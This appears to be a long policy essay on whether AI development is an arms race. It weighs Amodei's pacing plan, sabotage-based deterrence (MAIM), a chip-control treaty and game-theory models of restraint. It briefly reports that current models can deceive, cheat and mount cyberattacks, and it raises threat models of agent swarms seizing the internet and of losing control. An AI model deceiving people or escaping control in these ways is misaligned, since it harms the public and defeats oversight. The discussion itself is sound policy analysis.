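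Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording far too mild. The statement opens by describing a better future that is "not guaranteed". Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also saw no use in "security measures" against machines that could improve themselves. Mowshowitz shared some of these complaints but defended the vagueness, because it let people sign who agreed on little beyond preparing to slow down. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for being able to slow down, but not of when the signatories would do so.

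### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further in September 2026 and called for an immediate slowdown. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these faults directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He feared that a badly behaved swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

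The first part of Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside each company so that others can see whether it keeps its promises. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because a government can punish the bank.

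How much this reply weakens the plan depends on whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each company would hold back if it were confident that the others would too, so evaluators could be enough because they would provide that assurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would gain by racing even if the others held back, so the plan would also need penalties.

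The second part is common limits agreed among companies in democracies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objects to letting a few firms write the rules. Leading companies could choose limits that suited them and kept everyone else behind. Competition law is also an obstacle, since rivals who agree to produce less can look like a cartel. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, but Amodei thinks some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support.

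His follow-up essay in November answered part of the criticism by proposing a law that would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and give evaluators access. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the overall pace of frontier development. A law would provide the penalties Karpf finds missing and give legislators the final say, though companies would still lobby over the details.

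### Steps between rival states

The third part of the plan concerns governments that do not trust each other. Amodei ranks possible agreements from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, because neither Washington nor Beijing would give up much that it wants. Next, both would test models for dangers such as hacking before release, perhaps through a global standards body. This is harder because a rival could learn from the tests what a model can do.

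A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argued, in a passage quoted by ABC News, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make everyone much safer. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. Coordinating the pace of all frontier development, or pausing it, would be the hardest step.

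If a limit lengthened the doubling time in the earlier example from one month to six, a country six months behind would face a rival with twice its ability instead of 64 times. Coming second would be much less frightening, which is a strong argument for the limit. But if one country secretly kept doubling every month, after six months it would have 32 times the ability of a country that had started level and kept its word. Hiding a few missiles never gave a country such a large advantage. A speed limit therefore reduces the fear of losing only if each side can detect cheating quickly.

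The easier agreements would also do the least to prevent a loss of control. Two governments could fully comply with a ban on AI-designed weapons while racing to build systems that neither could control. Such a ban might still be worth having for its own sake, and officials who had worked together on it would find the next negotiation easier. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford is among those who question whether slowing down is feasible. Trying the easier agreements first would provide some evidence about this, but their success would not settle whether the harder ones could work.

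### When companies cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield identified five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is high trust, meaning each company is confident the others will cooperate. The other four change what the companies stand to gain or lose.

The stag hunt described earlier illustrates their effect. In that game, holding back made sense for a side only if it was more than two-thirds sure its rival would do the same. The table below changes one payoff at a time, by one point for both sides.

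| Condition | Result that changes | Payoff | What might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both hold back | 0 to 1 | Customers buy more from an industry they trust |
| Low exposure | One side holds back alone | −7 to −6 | Evaluators reveal a rival's cheating early |
| Low advantage | One side races alone | −1 to −2 | A law fines companies that skip tests |
| Shared downside | Both race | −5 to −6 | One company's accident turns the public against all |

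Each of these changes alone lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to one-half. Small improvements can therefore help even when no single measure makes racing unattractive in every case. The model assumes that the two companies are equal and that each chooses only once, so the figures illustrate the direction of the effects and are not a forecast.

Some of these conditions improved in 2026. The Hugging Face incident made the shared downside easier to see, and Amodei urged every company to act as if it had happened to them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He meant that people at each company would know that those at the others were concerned, and that the others knew they were concerned too. In a stag hunt, this mutual knowledge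 can matter as much as the concern itself.

Exposure probably increased, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company doing that has a great deal to lose by falling behind. OpenAI put off its sale, saying it would not list that year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead with its preparations, which Karpf takes as a sign that its concern about safety has limits.

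### How slow is slow enough

"Pacing" attracted wide support partly because few people had said what it required. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers it to a pause, after which he thinks the world would resume development from a worse position. But he complains that "no one knows what that means", and warns that politicians who feel they must act quickly will adopt whatever flawed version is available. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of ability. This definition is clear, but it doesn't set the level or say how long developers must wait.

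Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose limiting only the parts of automated AI research that pose severe risks. Companies would move staff and computing power from that work to safety research and to putting existing AI to use. The limit would take effect at a threshold reached only if AI self-improvement proved explosive, so people who expect that and people who expect it to stall could both accept the limit. Fist and Khan also want the United States to extend its lead to gain time to manage the risks. One reader objected that this would mean speeding up the research they want to limit. Export controls could lengthen the lead without speeding up that research, though they might also make China less willing to cooperate.

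People who favour a longer stop think all of this falls short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home cannot be enough. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown can be enough, although Amodei also calls for talks with China. If Lifland is right about the time needed, Amodei's plan depends on an agreement with China, even though it puts that agreement last.

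He would begin with a pause in AI research and development, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is one of the deals he has in mind. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

A pause would show that the US government believed in the danger more convincingly than a speech would, because the government would be giving up part of its lead. Chinese leaders might still treat the pause as a chance to overtake the United States. If the US lead is about six months, Washington would have less time than that to find out whether they had done so.

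## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

A third camp thinks rivals can restrain each other without trust, because each can threaten to disable the other's AI projects. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang set out this view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

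Under MAIM, the United States and China would impose on each other the penalty for racing that no outside authority can impose on them.

### How the threat would work

Suppose Chinese leaders see that an American project is close to giving the United States a decisive advantage. They can disrupt it, and they would rather accept the consequences of doing so than live under American domination. American leaders know this and expect that if they press on, they will lose the project and perhaps provoke a war, so they hold back. Chinese leaders hold back for the same reason when their own projects come close.

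Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already in roughly this position. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* why sabotage is feasible. Frontier development depends on data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

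A state that threatens sabotage doesn't need to know its rival's intentions or believe the rival's promises. If the rival builds a superintelligence and controls it, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, so the state has reason to stop the project in both cases. However, the state does need to know how far the rival has got.

A state would respond first with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and only then attack facilities physically. Each step would warn the other side and give it a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues deny calling for attacks. They want governments to keep the standoff stable by telling each other what they would not tolerate, building data centres away from cities, leaving those data centres open to disruption, and eventually allowing inspections. They hope this arrangement would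 last for some years, until states could move to something more secure.

### How reliable the threat must be

The more a government expects to gain from superintelligence, the harder it is to deter with threats of sabotage. In the earlier payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma, a side that races loses 2 but takes 4 from a rival that holds back. If the rival disables the project, the racer still loses the 2 and takes nothing. Racing is then worth trying if sabotage is less than 50 percent likely to succeed. If the winner took 20 instead of 4, racing would be worth trying if sabotage was less than 90 percent likely to succeed.

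Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that a country loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well keep going and hope. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the institute behind the draft treaty, adds that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can resume from a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. For the threat to outweigh the prize, a state might have to threaten things unrelated to AI, with a much greater risk of war.

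Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a country determined to race. That country would have to spend money on protection and would have reason to avoid the methods its rivals feared most. If it ignored repeated warnings, it would also reveal its intentions. This defence is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker claim that the threat would slow a race, when it was supposed to prevent one.

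The ability to sabotage may also lead to sabotage instead of restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modelled the United States and China as players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produced the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome was mutual sabotage. Adding the possibility of a preemptive strike made the situation less stable, while a shared risk of catastrophe could make cooperation possible.

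### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching nuclear weapons | Getting close to dominance in AI |
| Threat | Destroying the attacker's country | Disabling the AI project |
| Time of response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Does the ability to respond survive the forbidden act? | Very probably | Perhaps not |
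| Can the other side see the forbidden act? | Yes, in time to react | Perhaps not |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compared Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with nuclear deterrence on seven points. They judged MAIM clearly worse on four, including whether a state can tell who attacked it, and doubtful on the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test, because MAIM depends on acting first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliation. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, but a government can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

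Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND and one of Rehman's co-authors, believes the scheme is dangerous because it involves acting first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. MAIM instead uses the first strike to keep order.

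The difference matters most during a false alarm. A government with nuclear submarines at sea can wait for better information because it could still retaliate if the alarm proved real, but a government relying on sabotage may not be able to wait. As Mazarr points out, a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack altogether. If Ash is right that making a superintelligence and using it are the same act, the threat of sabotage stops working at the moment it is needed.

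Nuclear weapons also make the threat of sabotage harder to believe. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack might be too risky. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk such a strike.

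Whether a threat of sabotage is believable depends largely on whether AI would upset the nuclear balance. According to an article from LawAI, the winner of the race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and countries will take great risks to preserve deterrence if AI threatens it. A country has less reason to risk a war over a rival's data centres if it expects deterrence to survive. If it fears losing deterrence, it has a strong reason to take that risk but is also likely to be frightened and short of time, so the threat is most believable when a mistake would be most dangerous.

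### Red lines that nobody can see

The clearest red line Hendrycks and Khoja offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They expect the recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. MIRI thinks it might happen too fast for rivals to respond, and that a state would have almost no margin for error if it waited for the recursion to begin.

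A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and it is hard to say when, between this stage and full automation, a foreign government should act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down its power grid. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who don't know exactly what would get them shot down and so fly more carefully. In both examples, everyone can see that something has happened, even if they disagree about how serious it is, but a company may hand over the last of its research to AI without any outward sign.

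AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a government could misread a rival. The government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government that expects its rival to strike on a false alarm also has reason to strike first.

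A simple calculation shows how the harm an attack would do to the attacker affects both problems. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of harm if a rival dominated it, and 20 if it attacked the rival's project, mostly from the risk of war.

- If the attack is sure to work, the country does better to attack once it thinks the rival is more than 20 percent likely to be near dominance. An attack launched on evidence only just that strong would be a mistake almost four times in five.
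- If the attack has only a 50 percent chance of working, the country must be more than 40 percent sure.
- If the attack also costs 60, the country should never attack, because even when it is certain of the danger the attack saves it only 50 on average.

A country is therefore tempted to attack on weak evidence when sabotage is easy and reliable, but sabotage that is difficult and unreliable deters nobody. Rehman and his colleagues feared such hasty attacks and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

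Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They argue that governments would spy on each other and prepare attacks anyway, so it is better that they discuss their red lines and allow inspections. This is a good argument for talks and inspections, but a weaker one for leaving data centres exposed, which makes mistaken attacks easier as well as justified ones. MIRI also points out a circularity in the proposal, since a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, which other states can see more easily. The world would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time.

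Delaney estimates that there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole argument holds, so it probably fails even though he considers each step more likely than not. These figures are one analyst's judgement. Delaney thinks whether successful deterrence would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help with alignment, and how good a future shared with China would be.

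### Exposed or protected

MAIM requires each side to leave its AI projects open to attack, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to secure its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects could withstand everything except missiles, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and it is difficult to leave a laboratory open to a rival's agents and closed to everyone else.

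Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would hide, disperse and harden its own projects, keep up with rivals, and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, partly because resilience would not slow American progress.

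The choice between these plans depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps, far surpassing people in some fields but not in others, so that no country faces sudden defeat. A resilient country could then absorb each shock. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. In that case, resilience might only postpone defeat. Resilience would also do little to stop a rival from losing control of its own systems.

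### A threat that supports an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which a similar threat keeps the American and Chinese governments in a treaty that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes the terms. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and move nearly all existing ones to data centres that both can audit. They raise a shared limit on AI ability, then hold it for years at about the level of the most brilliant people while researchers work on alignment.

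The plan assumes that each government will cheat if it can. Each side's newest computers are within the other's reach, so if one side breaks the deal, the other can destroy its computers. The chips also eventually carry software that lets either government stop them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

This partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection that a country could win by breaking a treaty, because a cheater would lose the computers it needed. The treaty also makes the threat safer. Under MAIM, each government decides alone when its rival has come too close, whereas under Plan A both have agreed on the ceiling and auditors can report when someone exceeds it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will develop in the same direction, since wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

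Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that a government would carry out the threat. In the Cold War, fear of retaliation stopped each side from attacking. Here the same fear could protect the cheater, because a government that destroyed its partner's data centres would expect to lose its own. It might accept that loss if the alternative were domination. But in the paper's scenario, AI becomes able to do most office work and produces enormous economic growth, so the loss would become harder to accept each year the agreement lasted.

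A threat to halt the chips by software is more credible, because it is cheaper to carry out and a government could reverse a mistaken halt. A still milder threat is to start racing again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows in a model of two companies that this threat can be enough to sustain restraint, though not if the risk of disaster is low.

Enforcement would be harder with more than two countries. Forethought considers an arrangement in which the United States must rely on China to destroy Europe's computers if Europe cheats. China and Europe could then cheat together, and the United States could not stop them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also criticizes the plan for explaining in detail how governments would see each other's computing but giving them no procedure for making decisions. If the two governments disagreed about an ambiguous audit finding,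 each would again have to decide alone whether to attack.

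## The case that "arms race" is the wrong description

Critics of the phrase "arms race" dispute that a race is under way, though most people who want to stay ahead, sign a treaty or threaten sabotage agree that one is. The critics say the phrase misdescribes both the technology and what the competitors stand to gain, and that governments may start a race by believing they are already in one.

### A technology without a finish line

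In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States and China might be close enough rivals for an arms race, but that they spent far too little on AI to be in one. He used a standard definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who described an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, caused by pressure from each other. Spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year after inflation, and sometimes by 20 or 25 percent, compared with a normal rate of 4 or 5 percent. By one outside estimate, the American military spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion.

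The Pentagon's own requests for AI funding are smaller than that estimate, but according to Transformer they grew about 31 percent a year, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But Wallace's threshold applies to total military spending, and these requests were still well under 1 percent of it. Companies spend far more on AI than armed forces do. Scharre argues that including their money would make the competition look larger but even less like an arms race, because most of it does not pay for weapons.

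Like Ding, he compares AI to electricity rather than to a missile or a tank. An article from CEPA, another think tank, adds that AI companies are pursuing profit, and that there is so little agreement on how to measure a country's progress that carefully chosen statistics can support any story. The prize is also unclear, because "winning" may mean military or economic supremacy, as AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out. A government preparing for war would keep its best systems from other countries, while one that wanted to dominate markets would sell them widely. The marathon Ding describes, to spread AI through the economy, has no finish line.

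These points about definitions are the weakest part of the critics' case. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from Scharre's own think tank, CNAS, also starts from the idea that AI is a general technology, but concludes that there will be many AI arms races because the line between civilian and military uses is blurred. A test based on military budgets would miss the model that Anthropic, a private company, held back in April 2026, even though that model could have helped an attacker break into secure networks.

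A competition can also be dangerous without being an arms race. Scharre notes that in 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing and Europe had about a quarter. By 1900, after Europe had industrialized, Europe's share was 62 percent and China's was 6 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. A Chinese official who knew this history would still worry about falling behind in AI, even if the competition were only a technology race.

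Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's risks, has a stronger objection. She wrote in TIME in 2023 that one side in a classic arms race can at least get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares the competitors to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one of them thinks that another, Bob, might sprint, and that it would be safer to sprint first, more carefully than Bob would.

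*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that AI companies may be making a mistake by racing, so the common reply that they are obviously racing doesn't show that they are in an arms race. That also depends on what they would gain by winning. Grace compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If the horses contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by being first. The distinction matters because people use the supposed rewards of winning to justify putting others at risk and to dismiss coordination as hopeless.

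### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of both the race story and an actual race, including developers cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They acknowledged that the story partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

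Talk of a race can start one, even if nobody is lying. American officials hear that China is racing, so they loosen safety rules and restrict China's supply of chips. Chinese officials conclude from these measures that the United States wants to dominate China. The more cautious among them lose influence, and China becomes more secretive and increases its spending. American officials then cite the secrecy and spending as proof that they were right. Werner (2024) warned in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that us-versus-them language wins government support for AI at home but also gives China a reason to join the race.

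The stag hunt described earlier shows how talk alone could have this effect. In that game, holding back made sense only if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Suppose each government puts the chance at 75 percent, so both hold back. If hostile speeches lower their estimates to 60 percent, both will race, although neither the danger nor the prize has changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference, because both governments would race anyway. Anyone who thinks that talk can start a race must therefore think that the competitors would prefer to hold back if they could count on each other to do the same.

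There is good evidence for the American part of this process. Transformer dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022 and opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said this opening made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks race language is deepening mistrust between the two countries.

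It is much less clear that the talk has made China race. In a later paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this conclusion and largely agree with it. They see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, but fear that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

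These two claims are in some tension. Americans have been talking about a race since 2017, so if China is still not racing, the talk must influence China slowly or less than the critics fear. American actions may matter more than words, since Chinese leaders would have resented losing access to advanced chips however the United States had explained it.

Believing in a race can also cause harm without any response from a rival, because even an imaginary rival could put developers under the same pressure as a deadline. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

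### Who gains from the description

Companies can cite the race when they ask for public money and lighter regulation. In 2017, according to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave competition with it as a reason to relax copyright rules. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

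Military suppliers and investors benefit too. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal, told a congressional panel that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Shortly after publishing his case for staying ahead, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. By May 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

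Politicians who dislike regulation also use the race as an argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes companies using the same argument against competition and privacy rules. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that by 2026 a pro-technology lobby group was using it against Americans who opposed new data centres.

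Companies can use the race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips so that the United States stays ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company's position also suits its business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to supply them.

None of this shows that the description is false, because a company that profits from a threat may still be right about it. Companies also didn't invent the whole story. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks), a review of the academic and policy literature, found that the related idea of an AI cold war came largely from officials and commentators who saw AI as vital to national security. But Rendall and colleagues point to past cases in which foreign threats were exaggerated by groups that had inside information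 and something to gain. Governments would therefore be wise to check what AI companies tell them about China against evidence from people with no commercial interest in the answer.

### When the rival was not racing

Americans have twice hurried to build a dangerous weapon because they wrongly believed that an enemy was doing the same. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and a co-author, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) discusses both cases. In the first, many Manhattan Project scientists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb before the United States did. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a full-scale effort. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

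The Americans did not know this, and Belfield and his co-author think the scientists were right to begin. The decision to continue is harder to defend on the same grounds. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme either. By then the project had acquired other purposes, including ending the war in the Pacific. It also sped up the Soviet bomb, because Soviet spies stole secrets from it.

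The second mistake was the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The United States rushed to build its own. Once American satellites could photograph the Soviet Union, analysts found it had four such missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The army and navy had doubted the gap from the start, but their views were disregarded.

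Partly because of that rush, a president warned of a nuclear attack would now have only minutes to choose a response. Belfield and a co-author expect AI to produce similar mistakes because software is harder for outsiders to check than missiles. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't exist.

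States also make the opposite mistake. American analysts underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anyone who took its signature as proof of restraint was badly wrong, but the Soviet government also misjudged the Americans, and cheated partly because it believed they were cheating too.

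These cases cannot show which mistake is more common, because writers chose them as examples of mistakes. The Americans survived trusting the Soviet Union because it never used its biological weapons to dominate anyone, but someone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage would say that a country could not survive wrongly trusting a rival about AI. The best lesson is that a government should look for evidence of a rival's programme before starting a race, and keep looking afterwards, since its reasons for racing may disappear.

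### If the competition is real anyway

Defenders of the phrase can reply that the competition is real, whatever people call it. Scharre would largely agree. He thinks the major powers are in a security dilemma, in which each automates more of its armed forces because the others might. He also accepts "arms race" in the biological sense, in which predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains an advantage. Armed forces that keep speeding up their decisions to match each other could end up fighting wars too fast for people to control.

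This reply makes the argument about definitions largely irrelevant, because a government needs to know what its rival can do with AI and has little reason to care whether the rival's spending would meet Wallace's threshold.

Grace's argument holds up better, because she accepts that people are racing and asks whether it is in their interest. In the earlier stag hunt, however, racing was still the best response to a racing rival, because a side lost 7 by holding back alone and 5 if both raced. That example assumed that a second racer added nothing to the danger. If a second racer instead doubled the expected loss from catastrophe, from 3 to 6, each side would lose 8 if both raced, and would do better to hold back whatever the other did. So whether Grace is right that moving slowly could be best even for one country acting alone depends partly on how much danger each additional racer adds.

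Critics can also argue that competition does not make every valuable technology inevitable. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists several that people have held back because of concerns about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, even without a formal agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Few of these technologies promised profits or military power as quickly as AI does, so they are only modest evidence that states would hold back on AI.

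The claim that the most intense race is between American companies also holds up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the existing race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. Investment figures support this view. Transformer reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised around $2 billion through private funding and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. If most of the racing is among American companies, the US government could slow much of it by law, though it would still have to consider how far Chinese developers could catch up in the meantime.

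The warning that talk of an arms race can start one also holds, but only if both sides would prefer restraint. Scharre recommends that governments stop claiming to be in an AI arms race and spend visibly on testing their military systems, which would show rivals that they care about safety. The United States would give up little by doing both, since it could continue to compete and would need the tests even if China ignored them.

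## How dangerous must the technology be for restraint to pay?

The only difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt set out earlier was an assumed loss from the risk of catastrophe. Whether an agreement to hold back can work without penalties therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the point at which one game becomes the other.

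### The dividing line

Suppose that winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth *W*. Losing to such a winner costs *W*, because the winner takes what it gains from the loser. A catastrophe costs each side *D*. Let *q* now stand for the danger, meaning the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither builds the technology, both get 0. A's average payoffs are:

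| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| **A races** | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

If B races, A does better to race too, because the risk of catastrophe is *q* either way and racing gives A an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat. If B pauses, A gains by racing only when (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means *q* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Below that threshold, A does better to race whatever B does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, A does better to pause if B pauses, so the game is a stag hunt.

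If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good (*D* = 9*W*), the dividing line is 10 percent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the line is 1 percent. Only someone who thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than winning is good has reason to share Hunter Ash's view that the risk must be well above 50 percent before a treaty makes sense.

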